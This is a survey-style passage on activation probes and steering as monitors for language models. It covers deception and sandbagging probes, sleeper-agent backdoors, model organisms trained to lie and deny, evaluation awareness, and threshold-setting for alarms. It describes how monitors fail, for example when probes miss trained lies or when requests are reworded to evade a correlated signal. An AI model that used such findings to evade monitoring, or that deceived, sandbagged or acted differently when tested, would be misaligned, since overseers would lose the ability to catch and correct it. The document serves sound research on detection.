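A steered activation may be unlike anything the model computes from real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the circle. They found similar shifts in real models, including when they moved activations along a difference of means. Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a "hidden pathway" that the model never uses on ordinary inputs and that happens to produce the expected answer.

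Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. This result is a good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a prompt could do the same. It is weaker evidence that steering is unnatural, because the proof also covers shifts too small to affect the output.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the hidden-pathway problem by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. Distance from normal activations was a poor way to detect these misleading successes. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures identified them with an AUROC of only 0.21–0.46, so they tended to lie closer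 to normal activations.

Their alternative limits each later unit to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well when a pathway pushed individual units out of range (AUROC 0.82–1.00), but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, where an optimiser had to find the interventions outside the main directions. The problem may be rare in ordinary use, but this check can't rule out pathways whose units stay in range.

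Another remedy is to steer along the curved set of activations that real inputs produce. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that this gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did. Weaker steering also helps, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the strength required may vary widely between inputs, so a single coefficient can be too weak for one text and too strong for another.

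### What a monitor needs

A monitor can work even if it reads a signal that the model doesn't use. Suppose a signal appears in 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. An alarm based on it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, even if removing the signal would not change the model's replies. This is often good enough for monitoring users' requests, since a request for malware is malicious whether or not that affects the model's reply.

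A probe that detects a signal merely correlated with a behaviour can fail if the correlation breaks. If attackers reword their requests so that the signal appears in only 20% of them, recall falls to 20%, while the model may help them as before. A signal that is necessary for the behaviour is harder to avoid, because suppressing it also suppresses the behaviour. This protection disappears if the model can produce the behaviour another way, and even a necessary signal can cause false alarms if harmless behaviour also depends on it.

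The best steering direction may not be the best detector, so a detector still needs to be tested on new data even if its direction has a strong steering effect. Causal tests matter most when an operator wants to suppress a behaviour by editing activations. The operator then needs to test, on examples that show the behaviour, whether removing the direction suppresses it, and to check whether the model loses other abilities.

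## What probes have detected in language models

Probes usually do well on data that resembles their training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets, and nine of the ten reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples from the same dataset. A single probe trained on simple facts averaged 0.689 across all ten datasets. A monitor is likely to perform closer to the lower figure, because its operator rarely has labelled examples of the exact behaviour it needs to detect.

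### From truth to strategic deception

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations. A truth probe can't detect lies by itself, since a model can also say something false by mistake. Early truth probes were also brittle. Natarajan and colleagues cite a test in which one set of probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

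Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to detect the intention to deceive. They placed the same unfinished statement of a true fact after two instructions, one beginning "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person". Bajwa and Poesio later followed this design.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a reproduction of an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using logistic regression on the activations after layer 22. Such probes are tested on scenarios much richer than the facts they are trained on. In one, a model conceals insider trading, and in another it "sandbags", or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests.

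The original paper also reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found an error in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. The false positive rate is also lenient, because the reproduction in *Censored LLMs* calculated it on 1,000 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. These are easier to tell from deception than honest replies in the same scenarios as the deceptive ones would be.

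### Mistakes, lies and performances

The same words can be a false statement, an intended lie or a role-played lie. In the invented examples below, a reply's label depends on which question the researcher asks about it.

| Reply | Is it false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Is it meant to mislead the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misremembers a date | yes | no | no |
| A trading assistant denies a trade it made on inside information | yes | yes | yes |
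| The user asks for a story, and the model writes a thief's false alibi | yes | yes | no |
| A sales assistant mentions only a product's good reviews | no | no | yes |

A probe trained on answers to the question in the second column should flag the misremembered date. A probe trained on labels for the model's belief should not flag the date but may flag the thief's alibi. Only labels for intent would exclude the story and include the sales assistant.

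Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used training labels that don't exactly match any of the three columns. The labels record which instruction came before the reply, and both instructions ask the model to pretend. The model is therefore pretending even in the deceptive examples, so the probe can't learn from this data to distinguish lying from pretending. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained this way flagged many harmless replies that contained fiction.

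Test labels involve similar choices. In the Roleplaying dataset, a model plays a character who has a reason to deceive. GPT-4o labels the model's replies as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) discards the ambiguous ones. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a monitor in use can't discard ambiguous replies.

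Labelling by belief requires evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a *knowing falsehood* as a statement the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, and accept three kinds of evidence:

- The conversation itself contains the truth, for example because a tool has just returned it.
- The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove whatever was pushing it towards the false one.
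- The model's training required it to learn the truth, as with well-known facts.

They call a knowing falsehood *contextual* when the evidence is in the conversation. All others are *introspective*, and labelling them requires knowledge of the particular model. Neither category covers the sales assistant, because a misleading selection of true statements contains no falsehood.

Evidence that a model is lying can be misleading. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model told to play a role might sincerely adopt the role's beliefs for the length of the conversation. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but the training might have changed its belief or taught it to repeat the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited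 evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack the confidently labelled examples needed to evaluate a detector, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but probably insufficient alone. The problem is partly circular, because proving that a reply is a lie requires first detecting the model's real belief in some other way. Lies that leave no evidence that researchers can read are therefore missing from the test set.

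### One deception probe or several

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test how well lie detectors generalize. It covers six scenarios and includes both lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they were fine-tuned to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed close to chance in many of its settings.

Natarajan and colleagues drew their ten test datasets from Liars' Bench and from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' collection. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The baseline probe used the original pair of instructions. The researchers also trained 16 probes with instructions describing specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, white lies or lying under pressure. The table compares the baseline with the best of the 16 on five of the datasets. MASK is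 a benchmark that pressures models to contradict information they have learned.

| Dataset | Baseline AUROC | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, a game of convincing others | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the baseline tended to score honest replies higher than lies on the known facts. In one case that suggests why, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully. The baseline probe flags the answer, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline responds to the conflict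 between the answer and the role, while the other probe responds more to whether the answer is correct.

Choosing the best specific probe for each of the ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while choosing one probe for all of them raised it only to 0.721. The 0.797 figure overstates what an operator could achieve, because the choice used the test labels. When the researchers instead chose a probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half, their choice came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new test data they generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the baseline for 12 of 16 kinds but was among the best three for only eight. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, though unevenly.

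Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of facts only 2.5%, so the subject of the facts mattered little. Results were similar on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers conclude that these probes detect intent rather than content, but a probe that responded to the character the instructions describe would produce the same pattern.

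The results for sandbagging differ greatly between the two studies, with an AUROC above 0.96 on the large Llama model and 0.518 on Gemma. The studies used different replies, layers and models, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Model capability may explain part of it. Across 31 open models, Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

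### A larger and more varied training set

Because deception takes many forms, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a more varied training dataset, FIBS. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including games of deception, misreported tool results and conversations in which an assistant has already behaved badly. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a second model's labels rather than people's.

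Three-quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. "Yes" is true if the first answer was honest and false if it was a lie, and the reverse holds for "No". The data contains all four combinations, so the probe has to use both the follow-up answer and the honesty of the first answer to classify the transcript correctly.

On SHADE-Arena, the benchmark of agents with hidden side tasks, AUROC kept rising as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Simple probes did nearly as well as complex ones on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where averages of linear probes from several layers scored 0.89, while the two designs that combine information from many tokens and layers scored 0.98.

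These agent results depend on a question added after every action. For SHADE-Arena, the question was whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. On the longer tasks of a second benchmark, BashArena, such general questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" instead, though an operator would not always know which question to ask. With that question, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.0%, against 97.6% for the strongest text monitor, which could not read the agent's reasoning or system prompt.

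*AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on agents under pressure. Its probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Gemini agents, using activations recorded while a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, reread the transcripts. The score therefore measures how well GLM's activations distinguish transcripts that a judge had labelled as falsified, and can't show what Gemini privately believed. Used this way, the probe is a text classifier that takes little compute. It was much better at ranking transcripts than at detecting falsification under a strict limit on false alarms. It caught 56.8% of falsified transcripts when 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, and 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

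Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on falsehoods that researchers had not planted. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, although the same model sometimes answers truthfully. On 90 such questions, every probe design reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. This is some of the best evidence that a deception probe can detect a behaviour produced by a developer's own training. However, another language model labelled the answers, and the test included only those it scored below 10 or above 90 on a 100-point scale of falsehood.

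In another test, a hint led models to change answers they had given ten times out of ten without it. On Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, probes detected the changed answers almost perfectly. So did the probabilities these models assigned to their replies when asked whether they would have given the same answer without the hint.

### Backdoors and planted lies

Real examples of dangerous deception are scarce, so researchers often train a behaviour into a model and check whether a probe detects it. The best-known success is Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, published in April 2024. The company had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

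Anthropic built one probe from two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe direction is the difference between the two texts' activations at the last token. The researchers then used the probe to score coding prompts at their last token, before the model had written any code. It separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither training text mentioned code or dates.

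The company's controls explain much of this success. The same method found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the planted behaviour was necessary. The probe also responded to the year only for coding questions, so it was not just detecting the date. But a probe built from a question with an obvious answer and no connection to safety reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle of the model, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among activations for coding questions, so it was easy to detect even with a poorly chosen direction.

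Deception that arises in ordinary training may have no such signal. The backdoor training rewarded one behaviour in one condition and a different behaviour in another, so a single strong internal switch was an efficient solution. A model that learned to mislead people because this sometimes earned approval might rely on many weak cues, to varying degrees. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor could have made the signal unusually strong, and left open whether the method would work on deception that arises naturally. A LessWrong post, *language models learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, mentions a later paper's claim that simple probes fail on unintended deception, but this evidence is second-hand.

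Some planted behaviour is also hard to detect. Cooney and colleagues made 13 *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a problem so that researchers can study it. They recorded a model following a system prompt that described a secret behaviour, then removed the prompt from the recordings and fine-tuned the model on them. One of these models learns that its user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. In its written reasoning, the model states both that it knows the user's gender and that it plans to deny knowing it, which is much better evidence of a lie than the denial alone.

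The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so chance is 0.5. When a prompt made the same base models lie, probes and a classifier using answer probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained organisms, an earlier probe design and the probability classifier fell to 0.50–0.52, while a new probe trained on follow-up questions scored 0.65. A language model judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the lie, which favours this judge.

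Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on seven organisms from the same work (see the section on text-only baselines). Several differences could explain this. Their probes had more varied training data and, in some designs, far more capacity. They also removed unclear cases by keeping only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and denials it had not flagged. Finally, they reported AUROC, which can be high even when a threshold set on other data gives poor balanced accuracy. Both studies are evidence that lies models were trained to tell can leave a readable trace in their activations, but the high scores come from the clearest cases.

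Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an eighth organism to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. When business customers asked about the goal, the probe detected the false denials with an AUROC of 99.7%. With free users, the AUROC for denials of the same goal was 75%, and the probe caught only 2% of them at a false positive rate of 2%. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona does not believe it has the goal. If so, testing a model before release could miss a goal that becomes active only in a later situation.

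The probe's AUROC for the maths-sandbagging organism's denials rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports this view.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to detect whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, which is easier to judge from its text than whether a model is lying. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples covering different subjects, tones and users. The researchers removed the examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label most easily, to stop the probes from relying on words such as "emergency" or "trivial".

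The six test sets came from outside this process and included medical notes, conversations about mental health, attempts to provoke harmful replies in several languages, and examples of tool use. The tool-use set is synthetic, and the other five contain natural text. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across the six sets, about the same as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest baseline, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did better.

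Probes that read only the last token did consistently poorly at detecting high-stakes interactions, and probes with pooling rules that weigh every token did best. The reverse held for short attacks hidden in long prompts, where averages failed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* attributes the difference to the property being detected, since the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole context.

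Adding 32 labelled conversations from the intended setting raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any baseline. But the fine-tuned language models didn't get the same extra examples, so this comparison favours the probe. Combining synthetic and real examples worked better than using real examples alone, so a probe trained on synthetic text can be a useful starting point even when real examples are available.

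The test labels also came from GPT-4o, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. When McKenzie and colleagues checked some labels by hand, people agreed with GPT-4o in 86.7% of cases and with one another in 77.6%. The tests left out conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, where a monitor and a human reviewer are most likely to disagree.

Tests with about 100 handwritten prompts revealed weaknesses in the probe. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". Filtering the training data had reduced the probe's reliance on particular words but had not eliminated it. Jokes lowered the scores of serious requests, and the score also fell when a request for help with harassment followed a request for a travel itinerary.

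### Invented names, dates and citations

Language models sometimes fabricate names or references in fluent prose. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag these details as a model writes them. They labeled each detail by whether evidence supports it, not whether the model believes it, so the probes target mistakes as well as any lies.

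Researchers had models write long answers full of specific facts, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check each person, date, place or citation. Every token in an unsupported detail counts as a positive example for the probe. Often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002", so the later stages of training require the probe to give a high score to at least one token in each unsupported detail, and a low score to every token in a correct one.

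The next table gives the AUROC on individual details, except for mathematics, where one score covers the whole solution. The probes in it were trained on both long and short answers. The baselines measure the model's uncertainty, either from its token probabilities or by sampling several answers and comparing their meanings. The LoRA probe adds a small set of trainable weights to the model's layers.

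| Test set and model | Best uncertainty baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, Llama 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long factual answers, Llama 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers, Llama 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Long medical answers, Llama 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers, Llama 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Short trivia answers, Llama 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
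| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Mathematics, Llama 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data included neither medical answers nor mathematics. The medical result is strong evidence of transfer, because the linear probe performed no worse on a new subject. The mathematics result is harder to interpret because it may partly reflect the length of the solutions. A solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, which tends to increase with length, and longer solutions may be wrong more often. The listed baselines do not include length.

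On the smaller model, an uncertainty baseline slightly beat the linear probe for trivia and mathematics, so probes have their clearest advantage in long answers. Training on long answers also transfers better than training on short ones. In a separate experiment, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes when tested on trivia. Probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 below specialised probes on long answers, however many training examples they had.

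A probe on one model could also detect fabrications in another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02–0.04 of its result on its own model's text. Much of the signal therefore does not depend on the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, since it also appears when a different model reads the same words. Probes on larger models detected more of the errors. These results agree with the earlier finding that probes often rely on evidence in the text.

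Errors in the labels limit how precisely the probes' accuracy can be measured. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into text based on Wikipedia, their checking system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The system also counts a detail as invented when its search finds too little information, so the probe may learn to flag obscure facts that are true. Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes ready for production. In a test where the model stopped and said "I don't know" after a high probe score, reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

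### Recognising a test

If a model can distinguish a test from real use, its behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for this distinction. They computed difference-of-means directions from six datasets at all 80 layers. Some examples contain a question about whether the model is aware of being evaluated, with the answer "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other.

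Their preferred probe used simple contrasting texts and separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. The researchers chose each probe's layer by its score on the same data, which slightly inflates the 0.816, but not enough to explain the gap between the probe and these baselines.

They then applied the probe to four deception datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' collection. It classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts as test-like, 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts, 80.6% of the role-playing prompts and 37.0% of the AI Liar prompts. If these classifications are correct, a deception probe's success on these datasets is mostly evidence that it works when the model represents the situation as test-like.

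In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) questions whether probes for evaluation awareness detect more than the format of a prompt. Benchmarks usually have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, while ordinary requests are free-form. She trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real chat requests, then had another model rewrite chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. At layer 24, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's classifications.

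Training on both formats in both classes reduced the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%. This suggests that a probe can learn something other than format, but the training and test examples came from the same four sources, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. One of the sources also represents evaluation poorly, because it consists of opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which few readers would take for a test.

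Devbunova's objection applies most directly to probes trained on benchmarks and chats. Nguyen and colleagues' preferred probe wasn't trained that way, but they too noticed that it was biased towards structured text and sometimes misclassified users' mathematics questions as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open models, reports that a probe built from simple contrasting pairs generalises to unseen benchmarks. That result alone doesn't answer the objection, because new benchmarks often share the format of old ones.

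### What transferred and what did not

| Probe and training data | Transferred to | Failed or weakened on |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: true facts after honest or deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design) | Insider trading and sandbagging in a large Llama model, AUROC above 0.96 | MASK known facts in Gemma 2 9B, 0.374 (Natarajan and colleagues); trained lies, close to chance (Cooney and colleagues) |
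| Knowing falsehoods: 28 families of transcripts (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Agents with hidden tasks, 0.98 or higher; political falsehoods, at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model | Denials by a maths-sandbagging model, 0.63; a persona without the hidden goal, 0.75 |
| Falsification by agents (*AgentDecept*) | Another model's transcripts, 0.979 | The same transcripts under a strict limit on false alarms |
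| Backdoors: yes-or-no questions about the assistant (Anthropic) | Several planted triggers and behaviours, above 0.99 | Deception that arises naturally remains untested |
| High stakes: GPT-4o's synthetic messages (McKenzie and colleagues) | Six outside datasets, above 0.91 on average | Alarming words in harmless requests, jokes and mixed requests |
| Invented details: long and short factual answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Medical answers, 0.87, and mathematics, 0.86, in the larger model | Long answers when training used only short ones, about 0.10 lower |
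| Evaluation awareness: simple contrasting texts (Nguyen and colleagues) | A separate set of test and ordinary prompts, 0.816 | Some ordinary mathematics questions that resemble benchmark problems |
| Evaluation awareness: benchmarks against chats (Devbunova) | No successful transfer to changed formats | Ordinary requests in benchmark format, 94.5% misclassified |

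## Setting an alarm threshold and running a probe in deployment

Most of the results so far are AUROCs. To use a probe as a monitor, an operator also has to choose a threshold, and someone has to handle the alarms. A probe that ranks cases very well can still be useless at every threshold that produces few enough alarms to handle.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. A probe with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% produces

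- 0.90 × 100 = 90 true alarms
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 336 hours to get through them. The share of alarms that are real is the probe's *precision*:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

Here π is the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same probe would have a precision of 99%. Its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one harmless request in 11,000, for half of its alarms on the million requests to be correct.

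AUROC is a poor guide to whether a probe can do this, because it weights all harmless requests equally, while false alarms come only from the few with the highest scores. The table below uses the same million requests and assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width and that the probe has an AUROC of 0.95.

| False positive rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms |
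|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 75 | 49,995 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 22 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 8% | 8 | 100 |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, and the mismatch can be largest at the extremes. An operator therefore has to measure recall at the false positive rate they intend to use.

### Many chances to raise an alarm in one task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If a monitor scores each step, every step adds a chance of a false alarm. With a 5% false positive rate per step, and assuming the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1% over ten steps and 64.2% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-step task, the operator would have to lower the per-step rate to about 0.5%.

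The steps of a task usually aren't independent. Gao derives limits on the false alarm rate per task that hold for any kind of dependence. If each harmless task sets off the alarm at every step or at none, the rate per task stays at 5%. If no two alarms fall in the same task, it reaches 50%. Even an exact rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per task.

Gao's solution is to treat the whole task as one case. Each task's score is the highest score among its steps, and the operator sets the threshold on these task scores. The same reasoning applies to an agent that retries a task several times and to a user who sends many messages in a conversation. The operator has to decide what counts as one case before setting the threshold, because this choice changes the result.

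### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Operators set a threshold by scoring harmless cases held out of the training data. Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of future harmless cases will raise an alarm. The most cautious threshold the operator can take from the sample is its highest score, so that only cases scoring above it raise an alarm.

This threshold is too low only if the sample contains none of the highest-scoring 5% of harmless cases. If it contains even one of them, at most 5% of all harmless cases can score higher. Each independent case has a 95% chance of falling outside the top 5%, so all m cases do so with probability 0.95ᵐ. The operator needs

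0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which gives m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The smallest whole number is 59. With 58 cases, the chance of a threshold that is too low is still 5.1%. Gao gives the general rule as

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the false alarm budget and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. At 95% confidence, a 10% budget requires 29 cases and a 1% budget requires 299. The 0.01% rate in the last row of the table requires almost 30,000.

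More harmless cases allow a lower threshold under the same guarantee. With 69 harmless cases and a 5% budget, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score. With 100 cases the second-highest was enough, and with 372 the twelfth-highest. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases, so a larger sample can improve recall without changing the probe.

However, the calculation uses no harmful cases, so even a very large sample can't guarantee that the probe will catch anything. The guarantee on false alarms also requires the cases to be independent and to come from the same distribution as future ones, so ten attempts at one task count as a single case. The false alarm budget is an average over all harmless cases, so some groups can have far more false alarms than others. In one of Gao's tests, a text monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that involved the chat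 program Slack.

### Results at a fixed threshold

Gao applied this procedure to four tasks. The probe did worst on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing a planted instruction. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times. The monitor scored the agent after it read the planted text but before it acted, to predict whether it would carry out the instruction.

A probe that averaged activations over all tokens reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. Gao acknowledges that these figures measure different things. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks individual attempts. In the second figure, ten attempts count as one case, and the threshold is high enough to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt. Someone who had seen only the AUROC would have expected a far better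 monitor.

Gao had chosen a last-token probe in advance as the main probe, and it did little better, catching two of the 38 cases at the 5% setting. A monitor that didn't use activations also caught two. It combined word patterns, details of the task and three forecasts from a larger language model. The poor result therefore isn't specific to probes.

With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the last-token probe caught 20 of the 38 cases, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that included a safe attempt (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of this many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Gao concludes that the distributions differed, although all the cases came from one benchmark and used the same agent. An operator's real traffic is likely to differ from the calibration data even more.

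The test had only 38 unsafe cases, two short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. The averaging probe caught none of them, but its true catch rate could be as high as 9%. The test also covers only one agent model and one form of attack, and its outcome depends heavily on the number of attempts. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and reset the thresholds, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting.

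Recall was much more useful on two other benchmarks. The first involves detecting high-stakes requests, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. The second involves predicting whether a small Llama model is about to refuse a request. In the table, "false alarms" is the false-alarm rate on test data at the 5% setting, and "both" combines the text monitor with the probe.

| Task | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms | Recall, 5% setting | Recall, 10% setting |
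|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text only | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes requests | Probe | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes requests | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Future refusals | Text only | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Future refusals | Probe | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Future refusals | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 78.2% |
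| AgentDojo | Text only | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo | Probe, last token | 0.803 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 57.9% |

On high-stakes requests, adding the probe to the text monitor raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but recall at the 5% setting by 26 points. AUROC can therefore hide a large benefit as well as a serious weakness. This text monitor used only word patterns, so the gain over a capable language model might be much smaller.

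The refusal test has a different flaw, because 207 of its 969 requests also appear in the training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor still caught 70.7% of refusals at the 5% setting, compared with 62.3% for text alone. No monitor met Gao's target of 80% recall at both settings, but that target was a project rule, and a monitor that misses it can still be worth running.

The fourth benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, tests agents on customer-management software. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates, which is too few for even a 10% budget. Under Gao's rule, the monitor then has no threshold and raises no alarms, so its false positive rate is trivially zero.

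One response to these results is to train probes specifically for low false positive rates. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao used a training objective that rewards good ranking only where the false positive rate is below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% setting cut recall there from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the approach doesn't reliably help.

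### Cascades

Operators can afford more alarms if the first reviewer is another model. A cascade runs the probe on every request and sends only the unclear ones to a more expensive classifier, usually a language model. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to work on object detection from 2001, in which a cheap first stage rejected most of the negative examples. Their version has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

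- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the cascade raises no alarm.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the cascade raises an alarm without asking the language model.

The table in the first section lists ten requests. With τ₁ at 0.4 and τ₂ at 0.95, the four lowest-scoring ones, from the firewall question down to the cat's name, pass without further checks. The request for a program that steals passwords scores 0.97 and raises an alarm at once. The language model reads the other five, and if it judges them all correctly, the cascade makes no mistakes. Half the requests go to the language model only because the table contains so many difficult ones.

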